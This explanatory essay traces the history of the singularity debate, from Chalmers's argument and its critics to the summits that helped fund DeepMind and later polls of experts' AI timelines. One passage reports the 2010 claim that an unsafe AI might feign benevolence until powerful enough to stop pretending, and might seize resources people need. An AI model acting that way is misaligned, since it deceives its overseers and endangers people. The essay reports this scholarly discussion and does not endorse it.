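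At least one member, McAllester, expected a singularity, and he had chaired the subgroup on the subject. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Singularity* (2009), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, that McAllester thought it would definitely happen and could come within a couple of decades. McAllester expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became helpful. Later a computer would improve itself, and the improved version would do the same, in an "AI chain reaction". He thought computers would not be able to do everything people do until that happened. Fortnow disagreed completely, and wrote that human self-awareness and reasoning go beyond anything a machine can achieve.

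### Two later verdicts

Selman observed that opinion had begun to shift by 2014, but the next official assessment was still reassuring. Horvitz had started the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford University, which is to report every few years for a century. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, was written by a panel of 17 chaired by Peter Stone and appeared in September 2016. It found no reason to see AI as an imminent threat to humanity, and said that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own or was likely to do so in the near future. However, the report focused on a typical North American city in 2030, so it did not assess Kurzweil's date of 2045 or Moravec's of 2050. Horvitz had also started the AAAI study and Stone had served on its panel, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

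In September 2017, Brooks published a more combative essay, "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI", which included arguments that bear directly on the singularity. He thought people wrongly infer general ability from a single performance. A person who can label a photograph as people playing frisbee in a park can presumably also say roughly how big a frisbee is and whether one can eat it, but a program that writes the same label may be unable to do either. He also thought people imagine future AI as magic, with no limits that anyone could state, so no evidence could count against their claims about it.

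The third argument concerned exponential growth. Brooks noted that the memory of a $400 iPod, Apple's music player, had grown from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. Ten more years of doubling would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but Apple's best phone that year had 256. Buyers had as much memory as they wanted, and companies had stopped competing over it. The example is a good warning about trends that depend on demand, but it applies less well to research on intelligence, because it is hard to see when buyers would have enough intelligence. Oren Etzioni, who had also sat on the AAAI panel, spoke more generally at a conference reported in Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?*, warning that people who extrapolate exponentials "can be exponentially wrong".

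Brooks added that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, had taken thirty years to succeed and was an isolated event, so nobody should expect similar leaps at regular intervals. That prediction now looks wrong, because larger networks went on producing large improvements. Scott Aaronson, a sceptic in 2008, later admitted in *On being wrong about AI* that he had not expected such rapid progress. He pointed out that most AI experts had not either, and that Yudkowsky had wrongly expected progress to come from somebody discovering a revolutionary key to intelligence.

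Experts still disagreed widely in 2017. *IEEE Spectrum* asked another group when computers would be as capable as human brains, and the answers ranged from 2029 to "maybe many hundred years" (Crowder, 2017).

### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, observed that the idea had been debated more outside mainstream AI than within it. He suggested that this was partly because many of its supporters were outsiders, and partly because people associated it with life extension and other challenging ideas. The most careful statement of the argument for a singularity came from outside the field, in *The Singularity* (2010) by the philosopher David Chalmers.

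Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

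In Chalmers's argument, "before long" could mean within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so the argument can succeed even if all of Kurzweil's dates are wrong. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers thought that people or machines might well choose not to continue.

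Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, and that if people can eventually copy how it works, the copy will be an AI. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Fortnow would reject this premise, because he thought the mind was more than a machine. Most AI researchers could accept it, and even Hofstadter's doubts about the next couple of centuries are compatible with it. Chalmers himself said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years.

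The second premise depends on building AI by what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can improve to get more intelligent results. Having children produces human intelligence, but parents cannot improve the process to get a superhuman child. Programming and machine learning look more promising, because people can improve a program or train it for longer. The premise would fail if the only way to build AI was to copy a brain exactly without understanding it. Even then, running the copy on a faster computer would produce a faster mind, which Vinge would have called weakly superhuman.

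The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which repeats Good's argument with an AI+ as the first designer. Chalmers saw that the steps also have to add up to a very large gain, so he assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more capable than the one before, the 49th is more than a hundred times as capable as the first machine's designers. If the improvement instead halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation is more than about 21% better than those designers.

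Chalmers defended the assumption by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their ability is small on the scale that runs from mice to AI++, yet Turing's work helped lead to the computer, and most people design nothing of comparable importance. Small gains in intelligence may therefore produce more than proportionate gains in design. But other people's mathematics and electronics had made the computer possible by Turing's time, and an equally gifted person born in 1700 could not have built one. The comparison shows that talent matters a great deal at the right moment, but it doesn't show that each increase in talent would keep making the next one possible.

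He also tried to avoid measuring intelligence in general. His argument requires only one mental capacity that amplifies itself, meaning a system with more of it is proportionately better at building systems with more of it. Other abilities, such as scientific skill, would also rise if they were closely enough related to that capacity. This makes the argument more precise, but nobody has shown that such a capacity exists.

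### Would hard problems prevent an explosion?

Drew McDermott, who had warned AI researchers in 1984 that expectations were too high, replied to Chalmers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012 with an objection from the theory of computation. A program can solve problems in the class P in a time that grows only as a fixed power of their size. For problems in the class NP, a program can check a proposed answer that quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. McDermott argued that if they are different, there is no extendible method.

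Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that P and NP are probably different, but replied that McDermott had defined an extendible method too strictly. His formal version requires each improved program to quickly solve every problem of a certain hard kind, up to a size that increases with each step, but they argued that an intelligence explosion needs only programs that vastly outperform people. They also warned that the journal had printed a faulty draft of McDermott's paper because of a miscommunication, and recommended a corrected version.

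Chalmers's definitions support this reply. People are far beyond mice even though they cannot solve every hard problem, and a machine can be equally far beyond people without solving them all. McDermott's point limits what a superintelligence could do, as Michael Nielsen had suggested on the Extropians list in 1998, but it does not show that this limit is near human ability.

Walsh later used a similar argument. He wrote that even exponential growth in computing power cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster still, and that no amount of power makes an undecidable problem decidable. For example, a salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes to choose from. If a computer had just enough time to check them all, making it a million times faster would let it handle only 24 cities in the same time. But better mathematics can avoid checking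 every route, and by 2006 researchers had used it to find a round trip through 85,900 points and prove that it was the shortest. Walsh accepted that programs often do well on problems that are hopeless in the worst case, but replied that even the best shortcuts have limits. This is true, though people face the same limits and usually have weaker shortcuts.

### Walsh's other objections

Walsh predicted superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, between about 2046 and 2056, and thought many of his colleagues agreed. But he considered it improbable that machines would improve themselves exponentially and surpass people by orders of magnitude. He thought people might have to program much of the improvement themselves, "painfully".

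Walsh argued that faster thinking is not the same as greater intelligence. Borrowing an example from Vinge, he wrote that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also takes years of experience and training, which a faster processor may not be able to replace. This is a strong objection to arguments based on hardware alone. Good's argument, however, starts from a machine that is already as good as its designers. Speeding up such a machine differs from speeding up a dog because the machine can already do research. Engineers can also copy a program once it has learned something, whereas every medical student has to learn anatomy from the beginning.

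**Human intelligence is not a special point.** Walsh saw no reason why machines should take off just when they pass human level, which is only one region on a long scale from cockroaches upwards. He added that citing people's unique ability to design intelligence is circular, because it assumes that people are intelligent enough to start the process. The best reply is that human level matters in practice because people currently do the research. Machines that match AI researchers could enormously increase the number of researchers, wherever researchers fall on the scale. Walsh's charge of circularity is fair against anyone who claims that success is certain, but it is harder for him to press because he expected people to build superhuman machines by the middle of the century.

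**Getting better at a task does not make a program better at learning.** Walsh considered this one of his strongest arguments. A program may learn to recognise speech extremely well without improving the learning algorithm that trained it. Deep learning had advanced greatly because people used more data, larger networks and faster chips, and every improvement to the algorithms had taken human researchers a great deal of effort. People also find it much easier to get better at one task than to become better learners in general, and average scores on intelligence tests rose only slowly over the twentieth century.

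He was right about the systems of 2016. One can reply with Good's argument, since designing learning algorithms is itself an intellectual task. The comparison with people is weaker, because engineers can copy a program, change one part of it and run both versions to see which learns faster, which nobody can do with a brain. But they may not understand why one version is better, so each improvement could take a lot of trial and error, and a machine doing the same work would also need to run those trials.

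**Intelligence may have limits.** Walsh suggested that intelligence might have a ceiling. He pointed to physical limits such as the speed of light, which Nielsen had also raised, and to limits that seem to emerge from complex systems, such as Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. He conceded that people need not be near the ceiling, but saw equally little reason to think it was far above them. There is some reason to think so, at least for the physical limits. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its nerve signals travel at no more than about 120 metres per second, more than a million times slower than light. A machine need not share these restrictions. A larger and faster mind might not be much more intelligent, but if the ceiling is high, there could still be an intelligence explosion that ends when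 machines reach it.

### Gains that shrink and waits that shrink

Walsh's remaining objection was that returns diminish. AI researchers often make quick progress on a problem and then struggle, and he expected the same of self-improving machines. If each gain is half as large as the last, as with r = 0.5 in the sum for Yudkowsky's seed AI, the gains (1, ½, ¼ and so on) add up to twice the first one. The machine never stops improving, but its total gain is bounded. Walsh wrote that such a system would never more than double its intelligence, which is true if the first gain is half the machine's starting intelligence. But the bound could still be high enough to worry people. If the first gain is ten times the starting level, the machine approaches 21 times that level.

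Whether shrinking gains add up to a limited total depends on how fast they shrink. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, although it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10.

An intelligence explosion also depends on how long each gain takes. Suppose instead that every gain is the same size but takes half as long as the last, as the doublings do in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. If the first gain takes a year, the machine makes infinitely many gains within two years.

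| Number of gains | Total if each gain is half the last | Total if all gains are equal | Years passed if each gain takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 10 | 1.998 |
| 20 | 1.999998 | 20 | 1.999998 |

Suppose a machine's first improvement takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. If the gains also halve, the machine improves at a steady rate for two years and then stops. Equal gains are also unrealistic over a long run, because the twentieth would have to take about one minute. If building and testing a new machine always takes at least a month, the machine settles down to twelve equal gains a year, which is much faster than at the start but never reaches infinity.

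Whether waits shrink depends on a race between difficulty and ability. If each gain takes d times as much work as the last, but also makes the researchers a times as productive, then

time for the next gain = (d/a) × time for the last

With d = 2 and a = 4, each wait is half as long as the one before, as in the table. With the same d and a = 1.5, each wait is a third longer, and the tenth gain takes about 13 times as long as the first. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake is a claim that d is large. Walsh's history of AI is also mainly evidence about d, because the intelligence of the human researchers in it hardly changed. Good and Chalmers described a case in which a rises too, so the record of human research alone cannot refute them.

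When Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument in November 2008, Hanson drew on a broader record. In the first essay of their collected debate, he imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve one another. He accepted that such loops exist and can cause bursts of progress, but wrote that the bursts usually run out quickly and that at most three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy. This suggests that a is seldom larger than d for long. But the exceptions show that it can happen, and none of the earlier tools could do the research without people.

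Walsh also noted that whether growth counts as exponential depends on the scale, since exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The same is true of diminishing returns, which complicates his own example of learning algorithms that "top out" on a task. A program that answers 50% of questions correctly, then 75%, then 87.5%, gains half as much each time and can never pass 100%. But its error rate halves each time, so a scale that counts halvings would show equal gains without end. When an algorithm tops out, it may have reached its limit, or the test may be unable to show further improvement. To tell which, researchers would need a measure of the ability to do AI research, and neither Chalmers nor Walsh had one.

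## How did the idea reach the leading AI laboratories?

In 2006 Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference run by Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, also gave money to the institute. The first summit took place at Stanford University, and later ones took place in California or New York until 2012.

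Several prominent AI researchers spoke at the summits. Sebastian Thrun came in 2006, before he joined the AAAI panel. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google and co-author of the standard AI textbook, came in 2007 and 2012. David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team behind Watson, spoke in 2011. The organisers also invited sceptics. Rodney Brooks spoke in 2007. John Horgan and Glenn Zorpette appeared in October 2008, four months after *IEEE Spectrum* published their attacks on the idea of a singularity. Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, also a sceptic, spoke at the last summit. The speakers were therefore willing to discuss the singularity in public, but did not necessarily expect one.

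Some of the talks led to more careful work. David Chalmers wrote his 2010 paper after an invitation to speak at the 2009 summit prompted him to think about the subject again. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave a talk on self-improving AI in 2007 and developed it into an argument that machines with very different goals would tend to seek the same things. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues used this argument in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) to explain how a machine could destroy humanity without malice, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, which people also need. They added that an unsafe machine might act benevolently until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. They also listed the summits among their ways of drawing outside researchers into work on AI risk.

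### How DeepMind got its first money

The August 2010 summit in San Francisco had the largest consequences. Two of the speakers were Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy and computer game designer, and Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand. They had met at University College London and wanted to start a company with Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI.

Legg already had ties to singularity circles. He had worked for the AI entrepreneur Ben Goertzel, a regular speaker at the summits. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won him a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute.

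*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and the two talked at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house. Hassabis had been preparing for a year and planned to use chess, which he knew Thiel loved, to get his attention. Thiel and his venture capital firm then agreed to invest £1.4 million (about $2.25 million), which made Thiel DeepMind's first major investor. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, instead places the meeting at the summit itself. The difference matters little, because Thiel entertained speakers at his house around that time.

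DeepMind's founders had few other places to seek funding, because few investors at the time would have backed a company whose stated aim was AGI. In Faster, Please!'s *My interview with Sebastian Mallaby, author of 'The Infinity Machine'*, Hassabis's biographer said that in 2010 all the world's strong believers in AI could have fitted into one conference in San Francisco. That is an exaggeration, since Geoffrey Hinton and others were working on neural networks elsewhere. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, reports that Thiel was comfortable with the investment partly because it was contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream.

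Yudkowsky wanted a theory of safe AI before anyone built the machine, yet he helped a company that meant to build it. Legg disagreed with him about the order of work. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", but he thought that researchers could not make a machine safe while they disagreed about what intelligence was and how the machine would work. He expected abstract analysis to stay shaky until they had something concrete to study. This is a reasonable argument for doing experiments, but it is also convenient for anyone who wants to build AGI, and it includes no test for when a builder should stop. Legg himself worried that by the time mainstream researchers took the risk seriously, companies or governments might panic and start an arms race.

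### Legg's forecasts

Legg had predicted since 1999 that roughly human-level AGI would arrive in about 2025. In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he replaced the single year with a probability distribution (Legg, 2009). His most likely year was still 2025, his mean was 2028, and he gave a 90% probability that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

His first reason was computing power. He expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030, and concluded that hardware was unlikely to hold AGI back any longer. Researchers still had to find the right algorithms, but faster machines would help them search and let them use less efficient ones.

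The second reason came from neuroscience. There was good evidence that the brain learns from rewards by a method that computer scientists had also invented, called temporal difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate V of the total reward it expects from each situation, and corrects the estimate as soon as it sees what happens next:

V(s) ← V(s) + α·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the present situation, s′ the next one and r the reward received between them. α sets the size of the correction, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. If a player expects 10 more points, scores 2 and then expects another 12, the first estimate was 4 points too low with γ = 1. With α = 0.1, the player raises it to 10.4. The player can make this correction at every step, so it does not have to wait until the end of the game to learn. Critics had told Legg that this kind of learning had nothing to do with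 AGI. He thought that if the brain used it, a working design for AGI could use it too.

The cerebral cortex was the hard part. Legg doubted that neuroscientists would understand it soon enough to help, but he guessed that within ten years machine learning researchers would develop layered networks powerful enough to do its job. So unlike Kurzweil, he did not need anyone to reverse-engineer the whole brain, but his least certain step rested only on this guess.

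Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, objected in the comments that such a narrow range needed an explanation of why other experts disagreed. He named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who knew both AI and neuroscience and disagreed very strongly. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right." He said the few people he had asked who followed both neuroscience and trends in computing gave roughly the same dates as he did, though he admitted that the sample was probably biased.

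Legg was less certain than his curve suggested. In the 2011 interview he gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, if no war or disaster intervened. At the end of that year he wrote that his forecast had not changed, and described it as a log-normal curve with its peak in 2025, its average in 2028 and a long tail of later dates. But a curve of that shape starting in 2011 reaches 90% by about 2036 and leaves less than 1% for the years after 2050, compared with the 10% he left in the interview.

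He thought the people who built AGI would probably scale it up well beyond human level, and that the machine would take over the work afterwards, rather than improve itself explosively from the first day. The next stage "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even the best algorithms might gain less and less from extra computing power.

### Google buys in

In autumn 2012, two years after DeepMind's founding, deep learning produced a result that drew companies' attention. Hinton and two of his graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Each program could make five guesses per photograph. Theirs failed on about 15% of the photographs, and the runner-up failed on about 26%.

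According to Metz and colleagues, the Chinese company Baidu offered the three men $12 million, and Hinton, who had no idea what they were worth, held an auction. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out. Microsoft gave up later, and Hinton stopped the sale at $44 million because he wanted to work for Google. The bidders wanted people who could make neural networks work, and nothing in their account suggests that any of the bidders cared about an intelligence explosion.

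DeepMind sold itself for similar reasons. Hassabis disliked raising money and needed more computers. Hindustan Times' *Sir Demis Hassabis* quotes him as deciding that he would go to Google, get a great many of them, "and then I'll solve intelligence". DeepMind had built a system that learned to play old Atari video games from the images on the screen, using a deep neural network and a form of temporal difference learning. The version it published in 2013 beat a human expert at three of seven games. A demonstration made Larry Page, Google's co-founder, want to buy the company, and Google paid $650 million for it in early 2014. Facebook had offered the founders more but would not accept their two conditions: a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology and an independent board to oversee any AGI. The conditions show that the founders still worried about superintelligence when they sold. Google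 now owned the company, but the board did meet for the first time in August 2015.

Kurzweil joined Google separately. In 2012 he showed Page a draft of his book *How to Create a Mind* and asked him to invest in a company that would apply its ideas. Page persuaded him to do the work at Google, where he became a director of engineering that December. He led a team working on language, which later contributed to the Gmail feature that suggests short replies to emails. The appointment gave the best-known advocate of the singularity a position at a respected company, but it is better evidence of Page's sympathies than of the views of Google's engineers. Andrew Ng and Jeff Dean had started the company's main deep learning group in 2011, before Kurzweil arrived.

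### Why the word fell out of use

As the companies moved in, the Singularity Institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In December 2012 it had sold the summit to Singularity University, a kind of business school for new technology that Kurzweil had co-founded, and agreed to rename itself to avoid confusion. In announcing the new name, MIRI (2013) also cited researchers who had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They had also recommended a very general name, because an organisation's work can change.

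The institute had also handed over its public conference and its training in clear thinking, and it wanted to concentrate on technical research. In November 2012 it held a week-long workshop on logic and probability with four participants, as MIRI reported the following March. Two of them, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, worked at Google. A third, Paul Christiano, was a student at Berkeley who later led research on AI safety at OpenAI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* notes that relations with AI researchers improved under Luke Muehlhauser, the director at the time. In *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one writer gave a blunter reason for dropping the word "Singularity", saying it had "pretty much lost its meaning".

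The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) partly replaced "the singularity". The physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997, and Legg suggested it to Goertzel in about 2002 as the title for a book of essays about machines with general abilities. The term describes something to build and leaves open what happens afterwards, so a company can put AGI in its business plan without promising an intelligence explosion. AGI was not a respectable subject at first. Legg wrote in 2009 that most AGI researchers he knew left it out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank".

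Nick Bostrom took up "superintelligence" for similar reasons. In his 2014 book of that name, he explained that he avoided "singularity" because people used it in too many senses and it had acquired "techno-utopian connotations". Yudkowsky's institute had already preferred Good's term "intelligence explosion" in its 2010 paper. These were good reasons to change the word, but the underlying claim stayed the same. Readers who first met it in Bostrom's book might not have realised that the AAAI panel had rejected much the same idea in 2009.

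### What a co-chair of the AAAI panel noticed

In a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Bart Selman, who had chaired that panel with Eric Horvitz, described how opinion had changed. The organisers of a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico published the slides, and he probably presented them there. He recalled that in 2008 and 2009 the panel had felt that developments in AI needed careful study but not urgent action. The warnings came from outside the field and seemed alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically.

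Selman thought the main cause was that machines were beginning to see and hear. For decades researchers had written programs for planning, reasoning and search on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world, but nothing could. Selman wrote that even Thrun's driverless car had crossed the desert "blind" in 2005. Once perception worked, researchers could connect it to everything else they had built, so one advance could make many old programs more useful at once. That would explain why progress seemed so sudden.

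Selman also credited deep learning's success to hardware, and saw this as evidence for Hans Moravec's view that a lack of computing power had held AI back. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Many researchers had given up on neural networks and did not expect the change. He added that companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu were spending on a scale unprecedented in the field.

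None of the causes on Selman's list is an argument by Good, Vinge or Yudkowsky, which is striking in a talk on the intelligence explosion. However, he did not say how he had judged his colleagues' opinions or how large a "good fraction" was. He also still had some doubts. Computers could not reliably use common sense to work out what "it" means in the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam". Researchers who now saw human-level AI approaching also had no consensus on what to do about it. Selman suggested building in safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate AI to monitor it.

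### Bostrom, Puerto Rico and OpenAI

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave people inside and outside the field a common text. He wrote that the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving a system and how hard the system is to improve:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Once a machine does most of the work of improving itself, the optimisation power rises with its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, growth is only linear. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to I, the equation becomes dI/dt = kI², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if it came, would probably be explosive. He gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low, such as the possibility that a machine could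 quickly get much more hardware, but he had no measurements of it. His equation made the 1998 disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky easier to state but did not settle it.

Within months, the book had powerful readers. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Musk had worried about AI before he read Bostrom. According to Metz and colleagues, Hassabis told him in about 2012 that a colony on Mars would not save humanity if superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk, who had not thought of that, soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

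In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico. The physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had helped found the institute the year before, and both had spoken at the Singularity Summit in 2011. Tallinn's investment fund had bought about 1% of DeepMind. The guests included Bostrom, Musk, Hassabis, Legg, Selman and Stuart Russell, Norvig's co-author. They produced an open letter that called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands of people signed it, including Hinton. Musk gave $10 million for the research. The letter's request was modest enough for sceptics to sign, so the signatures do not show how many researchers feared a superintelligence. But researchers could now work on the safety of advanced AI without looking like cranks.

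OpenAI followed in December. Metz and colleagues trace it to an argument at Musk's birthday party that July. Page wanted people to merge with intelligent machines and was content to let the best kind of intelligence win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring his own kind. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and they decided to start their own laboratory. Musk was also angry that Google had bought DeepMind. OpenAI's research director was Sutskever, who had been part of Hinton's auction.

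So people who feared that the wrong group would build a superintelligence had started a second group to build one. The same thing happened in 2021, when Dario Amodei and about 15 colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI had become too commercial. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, and Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, had spoken at the 2012 summit. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that competition would keep the work going even if everyone understood the danger. He was thinking more of governments than of worried researchers, but his argument applies to both.

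### Two changes of mind in 2023

Hinton had done as much as anyone to make deep learning work, yet for most of his career he thought superhuman machines were a long way off. The Chip Letter's *The Infinity Man* recounts him telling Bostrom that he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. *The New Yorker*, which reported the exchange in 2015, also said that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and that he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

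In May 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. In interviews that spring he said that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had about one trillion, yet GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, contained hundreds of times as much knowledge as any one person. After decades of assuming that making networks more like brains would make them cleverer, Hinton concluded that GPT-4's learning algorithm might be better than the brain's.

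The comparison is uncertain because GPT-4 had also been trained on far more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, so its knowledge may have come from the data rather than a better algorithm. Hinton replied that a trained model can learn a new task from a few examples, much as people do. His other reason, which is harder to dispute, was that thousands of copies of one network can each train on different data and then share what they have learned by combining the changes to their connections, whereas people have to explain things to one another in sentences. Solomonoff had also relied on cheap copying in 1985, but Hinton could point to existing machines that were copied this way.

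Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind even faster. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had no idea how clueless it was. It gave a date when asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had made its second trip across Egypt. About a year later he said on a podcast that his core beliefs were collapsing and that human beings would soon be "eclipsed". Both the speed of progress and the way the models worked frightened him. He had argued since the 1970s that thought depends on loops, in which a mind represents itself and acts on what it finds. Signals in a language model pass through the network in only one direction, and he had never imagined that such a network could produce anything like deep thinking. The model does have a kind of loop, because it reads each word it has written before it produces the next, but this loop is far simpler than the ones he had in mind.

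In July 2023 Hofstadter still complained, in *The Atlantic*, that an essay GPT-4 had written in his voice was hollow and nothing like him. His fear therefore came more from the direction of progress than from the quality of the text. Both men had known the arguments for a singularity for years, and Hofstadter had organised a symposium on them in 2000 and spoken at the first summit. But neither changed his predicted dates until he had seen what the models could do.

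### How much the laboratories owed to these circles

In February 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to speed up AGI than anyone else (post reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in the subject, helping DeepMind get funded and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was teasing Yudkowsky, who was then accusing AI companies of endangering everyone, so the ranking should not be taken literally. The claim about DeepMind agrees with Metz and colleagues' account, but the one about OpenAI is harder to check because their account of its founding centers on Musk's quarrel with Page and his loss of DeepMind.

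Without Thiel's money DeepMind might have started later or smaller, though Hassabis had been planning it for some time and others could have supplied £1.4 million. The circles also provided a group of people who thought AGI was a sensible thing to attempt, which was harder to find in 2010 than money. The founders' belief that whoever built AGI first would matter enormously came from the same circles, and it helps explain why some founders kept starting rival labs.

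The Singularity Institute and its summits did not supply the laboratories' main technical method, deep learning. Yudkowsky and colleagues suspected in 2010 that AI was mainly a software problem that would require new insight and would not "fall to Moore's Law". Deep learning did need new ideas, but much of its success came from running old ones on far more hardware and data. Google, Facebook and Baidu all built large deep learning groups without help from the Institute. Yann LeCun, whom Facebook hired to run its laboratory in 2013, was openly scornful of the singularity. Without the summits, large neural networks would almost certainly still have been developed, but companies that announced AGI as their goal might have taken longer to appear.

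Some of the early allies have since fallen out. Thiel said in a September 2025 lecture that a modern Antichrist would be someone who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta [Thunberg, the climate activist] or Eliezer [Yudkowsky]", according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*. DeepMind's founders no longer have to hide their aim. In September 2026 their company opened an institute to discuss what should follow AGI, which the company says is close (Constantin 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

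## Did AI researchers expect human-level machines later than outsiders did?

In the 2000s and 2010s, most AI researchers expected human-level machines later than did the public, futurists and the minority of researchers who were trying to build AGI. By 2026, researchers' estimates had moved much earlier, the public expected slower progress than experts did, and the heads of AI companies gave some of the earliest dates. These comparisons rely on polls that invited different kinds of people and defined human-level AI in different ways. In most of the polls, fewer than half of those invited answered.

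### Polls of specialists, 2006 to 2016

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since its 1956 meeting on AI. Participants answered a poll about when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 who replied, 50 said never, 50 said in more than 50 years, and 23 said within 50 years. Most of the experts at Carnegie Mellon's conference on life in 2050 had expected human-level reasoning by that year. The wording may explain part of the difference, because every aspect of human intelligence could include emotion and perhaps consciousness. A researcher might think machines would reason as well as people but never have those.

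AGI researchers gave much earlier dates. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel polled 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference for researchers who wanted to build AGI, and published the results in 2011 as *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* The median respondent gave a machine a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. People who doubted that anyone could build AGI had little reason to attend, so the poll reflects the views of enthusiasts within AI research rather than the whole field.

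For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined human-level AI as a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which they thought such a machine would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The table shows the median answers.

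| Group | Answered | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
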